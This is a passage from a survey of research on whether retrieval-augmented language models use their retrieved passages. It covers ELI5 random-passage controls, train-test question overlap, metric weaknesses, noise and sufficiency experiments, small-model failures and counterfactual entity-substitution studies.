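Krishna and colleagues attribute much of the result to repeated questions in ELI5. People on Reddit often ask the same questions, and a generator trained on several answers to a question may not need a passage to answer it again. ELI5's creators had tried to remove repeated questions by comparing their words, but this method misses many rephrasings.

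To measure the overlap, Krishna and colleagues took 300 development questions and used C-REALM to find the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowd workers rated each pair as unrelated, on a similar topic, or approximately the same question. The researchers used the majority rating and then checked the ratings by hand. By this measure, 81% of the development questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic.

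The workers did not agree closely, with a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, of 0.29. Each question had seven chances to count as a repeat, so even a low error rate could inflate the count. If workers wrongly marked 5% of pairs as paraphrases, independently of one another, about 30% of the questions without a real paraphrase would still appear to have one. The manual check should have caught some of these errors. An automatic paraphrase detector found repeats for only 43.6% of the development questions, although it missed some genuine ones.

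Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) dispute the 81% figure in *CREPE*. They also compared each of 104 questions with its seven nearest training questions, but used a stricter four-point scale. A training question counted as a paraphrase only if its meaning and underlying assumptions were largely the same. For example, "What is the difference between centrifugal and centripetal force?" had a near-copy in the training set. Only 23.1% of the questions had a paraphrase by this standard, and another 31.7% had a training question with a similar intention.

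Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same question. Yu and colleagues also appear to have used their own version of ELI5, with older questions in the training set and newer ones in the test set. Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, compared questions automatically and also found substantial overlap, but less than Krishna and colleagues had reported. It is well established that ELI5 contains repeated questions, but the exact share depends heavily on how a repeat is defined.

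Work on short answers shows how far repeated questions can hide the benefit of retrieval. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets. They found a duplicate in the training set for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions, a set of search queries. Most of the duplicates differed by only a word or two. In one pair, both questions asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one named the band and the other mentioned that it was a movie. Annotators agreed much better than they did for ELI5, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, because two questions with the same short answer are easier to match than two requests for an explanation.

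They then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. These are the exact-match results for Natural Questions, in its standard version instead of KILT's:

| System | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

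RAG scored only three points higher than a closed-book model on repeated questions, but 24 points higher on new questions with new answers, where closed-book BART got almost nothing right. On TriviaQA, RAG's lead was 15 points on repeated questions and 28 on new questions with new answers. A dataset made up mostly of repeated questions could therefore make retrieval look almost useless.

But Krishna and colleagues' system did about as well on ELI5 questions it had not met in training as on repeated ones. If it relied on memorised answers, it should have done much worse on the new questions. Using the automatic detector's labels, it scored 24.2 for ROUGE-L on new questions and 24.6 on repeats. Using the crowd workers' labels, it scored 24.8 on new questions and 24.3 on repeats, though only 53 questions were new by that measure. Either memorised answers helped little or ROUGE-L could not measure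 the help.

Running the random-passage control on new questions alone would test this directly. If repetition made the passages unnecessary, random passages should make the answers to new questions worse. Krishna and colleagues do not report that comparison, so overlap remains a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect.

### Reference answers that owe little to Wikipedia

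A generator learns to use its passages only as far as they help it predict the training answers. Reddit users wrote ELI5's answers from their own knowledge, often with analogies and jokes, and the dataset's builders matched the answers with Wikipedia pages afterwards. The human answers share 9.1% of their two-word sequences with the retrieved passages and 3.8% with random ones. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to ignore its passages because of this weak connection.

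The perplexity result fits this explanation well. A language model is trained to lower its perplexity on the training answers, and relevant passages lowered perplexity on held-out answers by less than 2%, so the generator had little to gain from learning to use them. In a side experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained the retriever and generator together, which improved perplexity only when the search used the reference answer as the query. The generator could apparently benefit from passages that closely resembled the answer, but a real user's question does not retrieve such passages often enough.

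Results from the next system to lead the ELI5 leaderboard also suggest that training data matters more than answer length. Su and colleagues trained several generators on MS MARCO, whose answers crowd workers wrote with documents at hand. They then used the generators to produce long answers to Natural Questions and counted how many contained the correct short answer. The share was 10.4% for closed-book BART, 16.4% for BART with three DPR passages, and 43.9% for a BART version of Fusion-in-Decoder. So generators can draw heavily on passages when they write at length. The gap between the last two figures suggests that it also matters a good deal how many passages a generator receives and how it reads them.

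### What ROUGE-L rewards

The ROUGE-L scores could have stayed level even if the random passages had made the answers worse. To interpret a score of 24, Krishna and colleagues also scored answers written by people and texts that were not attempts to answer the question.

| Text | ROUGE-L, development | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
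| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest training answer to a similar question | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 | |
| Best-scoring human answer to the question | 26.2 | |

An answer that repeats the question five times scores higher than RAG on both sets. The longest human answer scores three points below the system, but volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer by 138 to 29, with 36 ties (68% to 14%). On factual correctness, they preferred the human answer by 65 to 2.

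The comparison is slightly unfair to the human answers. ELI5 has about twelve reference answers per question, and the system gets credit for its best match among them. The researchers scored each human answer against the others, and people who answered later could read the earlier answers and may have avoided repeating them. This might lower the human scores somewhat, but it does not explain why copying the question works so well.

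Length accounts for part of the system's high score. Its answers averaged 187 words, compared with 59 in a public demonstration of a BART model for the same task. When Krishna and colleagues cut the answers to their first tenth, ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. When they kept half of each answer, it fell only to 23.4. They think pre-training on whole books, which encourages long and fluent text, did more for their leaderboard position than retrieval did. In KILT's dialogue task, where replies are a sentence long, the same kind of system scored below BART and RAG.

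All this makes the 0.22-point gap between retrieved and random passages nearly uninformative about answer quality. But ROUGE-L's faults do not explain why the share of words the answers had in common with the passages also hardly changed, because that measure does not depend on how good the answer is.

### How far the result reaches

Krishna and colleagues write in their introduction that the system does not use the documents it retrieves, but in their analysis they write that they found "little evidence" that it does. Their experiment supports the weaker statement.

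Equal averages can hide effects on individual answers. Relevant passages might improve a third of the answers and worsen another third, leaving the mean unchanged. The word counts limit how common this could be, because a generator that drew heavily on its passages would share more words with them whether this helped or hurt the answer. But word counts would not detect a passage that changed only a date or reversed one claim.

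Random replacement also misses overdetermined cases, in which the passages repeat what is already in parametric memory. The generator samples its words, so two runs with identical passages produce different texts. Comparing one answer from each version therefore cannot show which sentences the passages affected. Identifying those sentences would require many samples per question, or comparing the probabilities the generator assigns to each sentence with and without the passage.

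The human ratings also have limits. Most of the volunteers were graduate students in computer science, judging answers about history, politics and biology. They could consult Wikipedia, but told the researchers that experts would be better judges of whether an answer was correct. They spent about two minutes on each pair and found partly right answers especially hard to compare. They preferred the human answers by a wide margin, so they would probably have noticed a large difference between answers generated from retrieved and random passages, but they could have missed a modest one. Treating their 257 decided choices as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 57% for the share that favours retrieved passages.

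The generator itself may be unusually poor at using passages. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer after it was trained on PG-19 but before any training on ELI5. They copied the text that the model was about to predict into an earlier part of its input. The model used the copy when it was within the previous 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but not when it was more than 2,000 tokens back. Replacing distant text with part of another book made almost no difference to the model's overall predictions.

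In the ELI5 system, each passage and each question was 288 tokens long, so the best-ranked passage began 576 tokens before the answer and the seventh began 2,304 tokens before it. At most one of the seven passages was within the range where Sun and colleagues found the model could copy reliably. Training on ELI5 may have extended that range, though Sun and colleagues did not test this. Still, results from a model with this weakness are doubtful evidence of how other models behave.

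Some evidence suggests that the problem went beyond this one generator. On ELI5, RAG and BART with DPR both scored below closed-book BART, and Krishna and colleagues saw no sign of passage use when they tried the public BART demonstration. Mahapatra and colleagues adapted a measure of how far an answer's probability drops when its key words are hidden in the passages. They report that BART-based models for ELI5 produced the same answers whichever documents the retriever found. Their study was small, and they call for more exhaustive experiments.

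Krishna and colleagues also did not report the quality of answers written with no passages. Any effect of merely having encyclopaedic text in the input would therefore not show up, because both the retrieved and the random passages supply such text.

On ELI5, neither ROUGE-L nor non-expert readers detected an improvement in this system's answers when it was given relevant passages instead of random ones. The experiment also shows a broader weakness in KILT's scoring, because the team could have submitted the answers written from random passages with the original page list and received almost the same score. As Krishna and colleagues note, the finding about passages does not carry over to short factual answers, where the correct answer often appears word for word in the passage.

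### Later use of the recommendations

Krishna and colleagues asked for cleaner separation of training and test questions, better metrics, simpler human evaluations, and a random-passage control in every study of long answers.

Researchers began addressing the problem of repeated questions fairly quickly, often citing the work on short answers. Mahapatra and colleagues describe a new version of ELI5 with most of the paraphrases removed. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, reports its TriviaQA results separately for repeated and new questions. The model did slightly better than the best earlier system on new questions and slightly worse on repeated ones, which a single average would have hidden. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) goes further and drops every Natural Questions item whose question,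 answer or Wikipedia page occurs in the training set, leaving only 307 questions.

Better metrics have been hard to find. *ASQA* (2022) introduced a dataset of long answers to factual questions, which researchers can score for accuracy as well as with ROUGE. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* uses human raters to judge whether an answer is plausible and whether a quotation supports it, but these ratings don't measure whether the model used the quoted passage. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that answer length still affects automatic metrics, including those that use a language model as the judge.

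*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), which reuses the preferences that Krishna and colleagues collected, found that expert judges also disagree frequently. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement between experts who ranked research reports was only 55%.

Researchers have used this control only sometimes. Su and colleagues ran it, but only on MS MARCO, where random passages did lower the score. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) includes a version for ELI5, in which the model receives documents that belong to a different question. Other studies remove the passages altogether. *CUE-R* (2026) did this for 200 HotpotQA questions, and the share that its model answered correctly fell from 58% to 22%. Such checks are still not routine. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026)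 observes that existing work on retrieval mostly measures accuracy or efficiency, and presents asking whether the model used its evidence as a departure from that practice.

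## Removing or replacing passages in later language models

Krishna and colleagues' generator had about half a billion parameters and was trained to write answers on ELI5's training set. Most current systems use much larger models trained to follow instructions, and their prompts contain both the passages and instructions for using them. Researchers have since removed or replaced the passages given to many such models. Relevant passages usually change what these models write, but how much they change it, and whether they improve it, depends heavily on the prompt.

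### Four conditions

A full test would run the same model on the same questions with no passages (closed-book, C), with retrieved passages (R), with random passages (X) and with a gold passage (G). The gap between each pair of scores measures something different.

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R − C | The benefit of the system as it stands |
| R − X | The part of the score that depends on the passages being relevant |
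| X − C | The effect of having any text in the input, plus any change of instructions that comes with it |
| G − C | The benefit once retrieval errors are out of the way |
| G − R | What a better retriever could add |

The benefit is the sum of two of the other differences:

R − C = (R − X) + (X − C)

If unrelated text does enough harm, a system can therefore show no benefit from retrieval even though the content of its passages matters a great deal. Krishna and colleagues measured only R − X.

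*Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (2024) treats the closed-book and gold conditions as lower and upper bounds on the quality of the information a model can receive. These conditions do not bound the model's score, because in several of the experiments below, models did worse with retrieved passages than with none.

### Long answers from larger models

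In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2021 experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca 271 ELI5 questions, with three or four snippets of about 100 words each per question. The snippets came from one of four sources: pages that people had chosen while writing their own answers, pages found by OpenAI's WebGPT, pages from a plain Bing search, or pages WebGPT had found for a different question. The last set served as the random passages. They did not fine-tune either model on ELI5.

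The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's wording is under a separate, older model. The last column gives the share of sentences that an automatic classifier labeled as supported by WebGPT's documents.

| Documents in the input | Words per answer | Perplexity | Sentences supported by WebGPT's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 6.1 | 34% |
| Random | 183 | 6.8 | 34% |
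| Bing | 179 | 9.0 | 31% |
| Chosen by people | 172 | 10.9 | 38% |
| WebGPT's | 185 | 11.6 | 74% |

Answers became shorter with both relevant and random documents, so the shortening has little to do with relevance. The wording changed much more with relevant documents than with random ones. The supported share of GPT-3.5's sentences (last column) more than doubled when the model had the documents. This is the clearest contrast with 2021, when Krishna and colleagues' system shared about as many words with the retrieved passages whether or not it had received them.

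Human annotators found a larger gap. They checked almost 3,900 sentences and judged that WebGPT's documents supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when the model had those documents and 22% when it had none. For Alpaca the figures were 61% and 23%. The difference is evidence that the models used the documents, because only the input changed between runs. Support alone would not show this, since 22% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote from memory also happened to match the documents.

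The order of information in the answers also suggests that the models used the documents. Information from early in the documents tended to appear early in the answer, and this pattern weakened when Chen and colleagues shuffled the documents. The final sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely as the others to lack support in the documents.

Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one: Krishna and colleagues' generator was trained on passages that were rarely relevant, and it could have memorised answers to repeated questions. Both are plausible, but the experiments also differ in model size, document source and prompt, which told GPT-3.5 to use information from the documents. Chen and colleagues showed that the model used the documents on ELI5 and that the documents supported its answers, but they did not measure whether the answers got better.

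*RaLLe* (2023) suggests that the benefit would have been hard to see with KILT's own metrics. It tests Llama 2 and other general-purpose models on KILT's datasets, with and without retrieval, and finds that retrieval can raise scores on the benchmark's tasks except ELI5. Some of these models beat KILT's closed-book BART baseline on individual datasets without any training for the benchmark, so later generators also store more knowledge in their parameters.

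Such studies are hard to compare because each uses its own combination of retriever, model, dataset and metric. Rau, Déjean and colleagues (2024) describe inconsistent benchmarking as a major obstacle to working out what each component contributes, and they built the BERGEN toolkit to standardise these experiments.

### When random passages appeared to help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave four small models the gold passage for each of 10,000 Natural Questions queries, then added other passages. Some were "distracting", meaning the retriever ranked them highly although they did not contain the answer. Others came from random parts of Wikipedia.

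Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, answered 11% of the questions closed-book and 56% with the gold passage. Placing one distracting passage before the gold one lowered the score to 43%, while placing fourteen random passages there gave 59%, slightly higher than with the gold passage alone. Another model, MPT, rose from 21% to 29% with four random passages, but Falcon did not improve. When the gold passage came first, with the fourteen random passages between it and the question, Llama 2 scored 35%.

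The paper's best-known result is a 35% relative gain in accuracy from adding random passages to retrieved ones. With four retrieved passages, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%. Text from Reddit and strings of random words worked as well as text from Wikipedia. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model may concentrate its attention too narrowly when its input contains little text, but they did not settle on an explanation.

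If irrelevant text can raise accuracy, part of the benefit of retrieval might come from the mere presence of passages. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, tested whether irrelevant text really has this effect. They first reproduced the effect with the original settings, in which models were told to extract an answer of at most five tokens, could reply "NO-RES" if the documents did not answer the question, and had every output cut off after 15 tokens. Running the models at higher numerical precision did not change the result.

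They then tried newer models, using each model's own chat format. They also raised the token limit from five to 100 and removed the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the gold passage next to the question.

| Model | Original settings, gold only | Original settings, 14 random added | Revised settings, gold only | Revised settings, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
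| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the original settings, almost three quarters of Llama 3's outputs with the gold passage alone were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a repeat of the length limit. Adding random passages happened to make these placeholders less common, so Llama 3 seemed to gain 53 points from them. Under the revised settings, random passages made every model slightly worse.

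The "NO-RES" option was partly responsible for the apparent gain from noise. With the chat format and the longer limit but the old wording, Llama 2 still rose from 54.7% to 68.9% when noise was added. Over half of its wrong answers with the gold passage alone contained the refusal code, although the passage contained the answer. The gain disappeared when Mazuryk and colleagues removed the option.

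The rebuttal is incomplete because Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised settings only with a gold passage. The 35% gain came from adding noise to retrieved passages, and they reproduced it under the original settings but did not test it under the revised ones. Qwen2.5 also still gained about two points with one alternative wording. The higher scores are partly due to lenient marking, since an output counts as correct if it contains the answer anywhere, and a longer output has more chances to include it. Even so, changing the settings moved Qwen2.5's accuracy by 27 points with the same gold passage in its input, far more than the random passages did.

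### Correct answers from insufficient passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked how often models answer correctly when the passages do not contain enough information. They call a context sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question, even a false one, so the label does not depend on having a reference answer. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

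The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. It then examined about 1,450 questions from three datasets. More than half of the contexts supplied with one dataset, Musique, were insufficient. The leading models of the time still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context.

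Joren and colleagues think that parametric memory explains most of these answers. It does not explain all of them, because many remained after they excluded questions that the model also answered correctly closed-book. When they read through examples, they found several other routes to a correct answer:

- The model could guess. A yes-or-no question gives it an even chance, and a question about which of two bands has more members is little harder.
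- The question was ambiguous, and the model picked the intended reading.
- The passages held part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* who had also played a role in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses, but the model had to know their other roles.
- The automatic labels were wrong.

The *Claudine's Return* passages probably contributed to the answer without fully supporting it. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for experimenters. If a model guesses wrongly without passages and correctly with them, a count of improved answers attributes the improvement to the passages even though it was due to chance.

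Models also declined to answer less often when they had passages. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini probably declined every question without passages because of its instructions, since it must have known some of the answers. When the context was insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that require several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident.

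Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, because refusing whenever the context is insufficient would lose all the correct answers that models give in those cases. This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

### Small models that fail with the answer in the passage

The results so far suggest that capable models can extract an answer from a passage that contains it. Pandey (2026) argues in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer mostly fail to do this.

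In the main experiment, Pandey tested SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Pandey split each model's questions by whether it answered them correctly closed-book. The "oracle" condition used a passage containing the answer, which a search of the passage collection found for 756 questions. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' exact-match scores on those 756 questions, in per cent.

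| Model size | Answered closed-book | Unknown questions, retrieved | Unknown questions, oracle | Known questions, retrieved | Known questions, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

By construction, each model scores 0 on its unknown questions and 100 on its known ones without passages. The 7-billion model therefore gained 8 points on the 81.5% of questions it did not know and lost 51.2 points on the 18.5% it did:

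0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0

Retrieval lowered the model's score by three points overall, while oracle passages raised it by 4.2 points. SmolLM2 answered no questions correctly with passages, but it had answered only 11 correctly without them.

Pandey used automatic rules to sort the 2,588 oracle failures into types. The largest group was answers with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which made up 61% of failures for the 7-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 3-billion-parameter model and all of them for SmolLM2. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-parameter model described it as a body of water. Refusals were the next largest group for the largest model, at 24%. Other answers picked the wrong item from the passage, such as naming Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. Another 7–8% were correct or partly correct but failed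 exact match because of their wording.

These figures probably overstate how badly small models read. Mazuryk and colleagues gave the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gold passages from Natural Questions, and it answered 87% of questions correctly under their revised settings, compared with about 23% overall in Pandey's oracle results. Exact-match scoring, compressed 4-bit weights and the harder HotpotQA questions account for part of the gap.

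The choice of passages may account for more. Pandey used a collection with about 2% of English Wikipedia, so it would hold the article that annotators had marked for only about one question in fifty. Yet for three quarters of the questions, it had a passage containing the answer's wording. Other articles can state the same fact, but many of these matches are probably incidental. For example, a passage can mention Denmark without saying anything about Jutland. In such cases a refusal is the right response to the passage, and an answer with no overlap does not show that the model failed to read it. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed results by at most one point, but this check would not reveal a faulty share much larger than 15%.

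The selection of known questions introduces another bias, which explains part of their loss. They all start at 100%, so any variation between runs can only lower the score, as can a longer answer that no longer matches exactly.

In Pandey's pilot with 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model answered closed-book, without seeing the retrieved passages. It got 37% of questions right when those passages contained the answer and 10% when they did not. Questions for which retrieval succeeds are thus much easier to answer from memory too, so higher accuracy on KILT when the right page comes first is weak evidence that models use the passages.

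In *RAG in the Wild*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues tested models with a large, mixed collection of sources and found that retrieval mainly benefits smaller models. This appears to conflict with Pandey's conclusion. Both findings could hold if a model needs a minimum level of skill to find an answer in a passage and, beyond that point, gains less from retrieval as its memory grows.

### "Only on the provided context"

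The most extreme result comes from *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), which tested only the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The study was designed to measure how the model responds to tampered passages, but it also included control runs with untouched passages, with no passages, and with true passages on unrelated subjects. The questions came from FEVER's subject matter and were mostly about famous people and places.

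| Condition (147 runs each) | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0% |
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

In the notation used above, R − C is −6.1 points and R − X is +77.6. Someone who saw only the closed-book comparison would conclude that retrieval was useless or slightly harmful, while someone who saw only the random-passage control would conclude that the system depended on its passages completely. Both measurements are correct, and they are compatible because the model stopped giving answers it knew when its input contained irrelevant text (X − C is −83.7).

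The losses under clean retrieval follow the same pattern. For example, the model named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when it answered without retrieved passages, but replied that it did not have enough information when it was given passages that did not answer the question.

The prompt explains this behaviour. Fasolino told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". This rules out answers from memory, even accurate ones, so a model trained to follow instructions can abstain when no passage contains the answer, even if it could have answered without one. Krishna and colleagues' generator, by contrast, had learned from Reddit answers and was never penalised in training for writing from memory.

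The experiment does not isolate the effect of that sentence. As Fasolino points out, the closed-book runs needed a different prompt, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The 83.7-point drop therefore reflects two changes, the irrelevant passages and the ban on using memory. A run with the irrelevant passages and permission to use memory would separate their effects. The sample is also small, with 37 distinct questions repeated across 147 runs, so the six-point advantage of closed-book answering is only nine runs. The difference between 77.6% and zero is too large for sample size to explain.

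Other experiments support parts of the explanation. When Mazuryk and colleagues replaced their revised instruction with a softer one that let models say they were unsure, Qwen2.5's accuracy with the gold passage alone fell from 87% to 76%. Chen and colleagues briefly tested GPT-4 with random documents, and its answers shrank from 480 words to 37 because it often declined to answer. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 mostly wrote as it did without documents. Models evidently differ in how strictly they follow an instruction to use the documents.

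Allowing a model to answer from memory may not undo the harm done by retrieved passages. Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, "Use context only if it helps; otherwise rely on your own knowledge." With retrieved passages, its exact match was 12.5% under this prompt and 12.0% under the stricter default, compared with 19.5% closed-book. A larger model might have made better use of the permission.

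### What replacing passages leaves hidden

Few experiments include all four conditions. The table shows percentage accuracy for those that scored short answers. The rows use different questions and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and model | Closed-book | Retrieved | Irrelevant only | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 2 (7 billion) | 11 | 19, on separate questions | | 56 |
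| Mazuryk and colleagues, Qwen2.5 (7 billion), revised settings | | | | 87 |
| Pandey, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 18.5 | 15.5 | | 23, with doubtful gold passages |
| Fasolino, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 84 | 78 | 0 | |

Chen and colleagues ran versions of all four for long answers, but they did not score the answers for quality. They checked 20 questions and found that the documents people had chosen were sufficient for only half of them.

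Even a complete set of scores would miss many cases of use, because a passage that repeats what the model already knows may not change its score. Suppose Fasolino's model were allowed to answer from memory and random passages did not lower its accuracy. It would then score about 84% with random passages, so relevant ones could add at most 16 points, even if the model copied every answer from them. For Llama 2, which answered 11% of its Natural Questions queries correctly closed-book, the limit is 89 points. The test becomes less sensitive as models learn more, so a shrinking difference between scores with retrieved and random passages does not show that newer models use their passages less.

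A strict prompt removes that ceiling but introduces another ambiguity. Fasolino's model answered only when its passages were relevant, so by the causal definition it used them. But the passages might only have triggered an answer whose wording came from the model's memory. The control runs alone therefore cannot establish Fasolino's conclusion that the context "replaces" parametric knowledge. Testing that conclusion requires passages that contradict the answers the model gives from memory.

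## Experiments in which passages contradict what the model knows

When a passage contradicts what a model has in memory, the model's answer shows which of the two it followed. Counterfactual substitution, which replaces a fact in the passage with a false one, can therefore reveal that a model uses the passage even when it already knows the original fact. Removing the passage misses these cases because the model can still answer from memory. Substitution also stays sensitive as models learn more, because an experimenter can contradict a famous fact as easily as an obscure one.

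### Entity substitution and the memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the editing. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name or number, usually of the same type. For a question about who the United States fought in the First World War, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917. The model answered "Germany" with both the original and the edited passage.

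To summarise many such tests, Longpre and colleagues use the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model still gives the original answer after the edit, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly with the original passages. After the edits, it gives the original answer to 30 of them, the substitute to 120 and something else to 50. Its memorisation ratio is 30 / (30 + 120), or 20%.

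The ratio leaves out the 50 other answers. These can be a large group, and some are strange. When an edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". (The correct translation is "The Crazy Chicken".)

A low ratio can also be misleading. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, without checking whether it could answer them closed-book. If the model never knew an answer, repeating the substitute shows that it can copy from a passage, but not that the passage overrode its memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about questions with very low ratios.

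### Retrieval quality during training

Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 generator on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, then tested it on gold passages and on copies in which a substitute replaced the answer. On the edited copies, the model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The memorisation ratio, which is the share of original answers among all original and substitute answers given, was 27% for development questions whose answers also occurred in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. For questions whose answers occurred in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

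Longpre and colleagues varied retrieval quality during training by training several generators with the top-ranked passage replaced by one from further down the retriever's list. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio. All the generators were tested on the same edited gold passages, so the difference came from training. A generator can learn to copy an answer that is in its passage, but when the answer is missing, it can reduce its training error only by memorising or guessing.

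This supports Krishna and colleagues' suspicion that their generator learned to ignore its passages because they had little connection to the training answers.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding edited passages to the training set with the substitute as the correct answer. This made the set about a quarter larger. The memorisation ratio on development questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on development questions with new answers, tested with unedited passages, rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

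The remedy probably makes a generator more vulnerable to false passages, because it trains the generator to repeat whatever its passage contains. In another test, Longpre and colleagues made the edits nonsensical, for example by putting a person's name where a date belonged. On questions with familiar answers, the generator kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a number or date. They point out that this gives some accidental protection against false passages.

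Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, reached a different conclusion about how much generators rely on memory. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read up to 100 passages, and replaced the answer in every passage. The table gives their results for Natural Questions. The "other" column covers everything except the original and substitute answers.

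| Passages in training | Passages in test | Retrieved sets of the training size that contain the answer | Original answer | Substitute | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7% | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

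With 100 passages, the generator almost never fell back on its original answer. On TriviaQA the ratio was somewhat higher, at 8.5%.

Chen, Zhang and Choi attribute the disagreement to the number of passages used in training. A generator trained on one retrieved passage has the answer in its input about half the time, while one trained on 100 has it nearly 90% of the time. The fourth row of the table supports this explanation, since a generator trained on 100 passages but tested on one had a ratio of 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a generator trained and tested on one. The two studies therefore agree on the mechanism, and their results differ largely because Longpre and colleagues trained with weaker retrieval.

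The number of passages does not explain the whole gap, because even with one passage Chen, Zhang and Choi measured 14.1%, about half of the 27% in the earlier study. They used a different version of Natural Questions and edited retrieved passages instead of gold ones, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

A generator with a low memorisation ratio can still misread its passages. In another experiment, Chen, Zhang and Choi negated sentences that contained the answer, changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Even when they had negated every such sentence, the generator still gave the same answer 71% of the time. It apparently copied a date from a suitable place in the passages, even though they no longer supported it as the answer.

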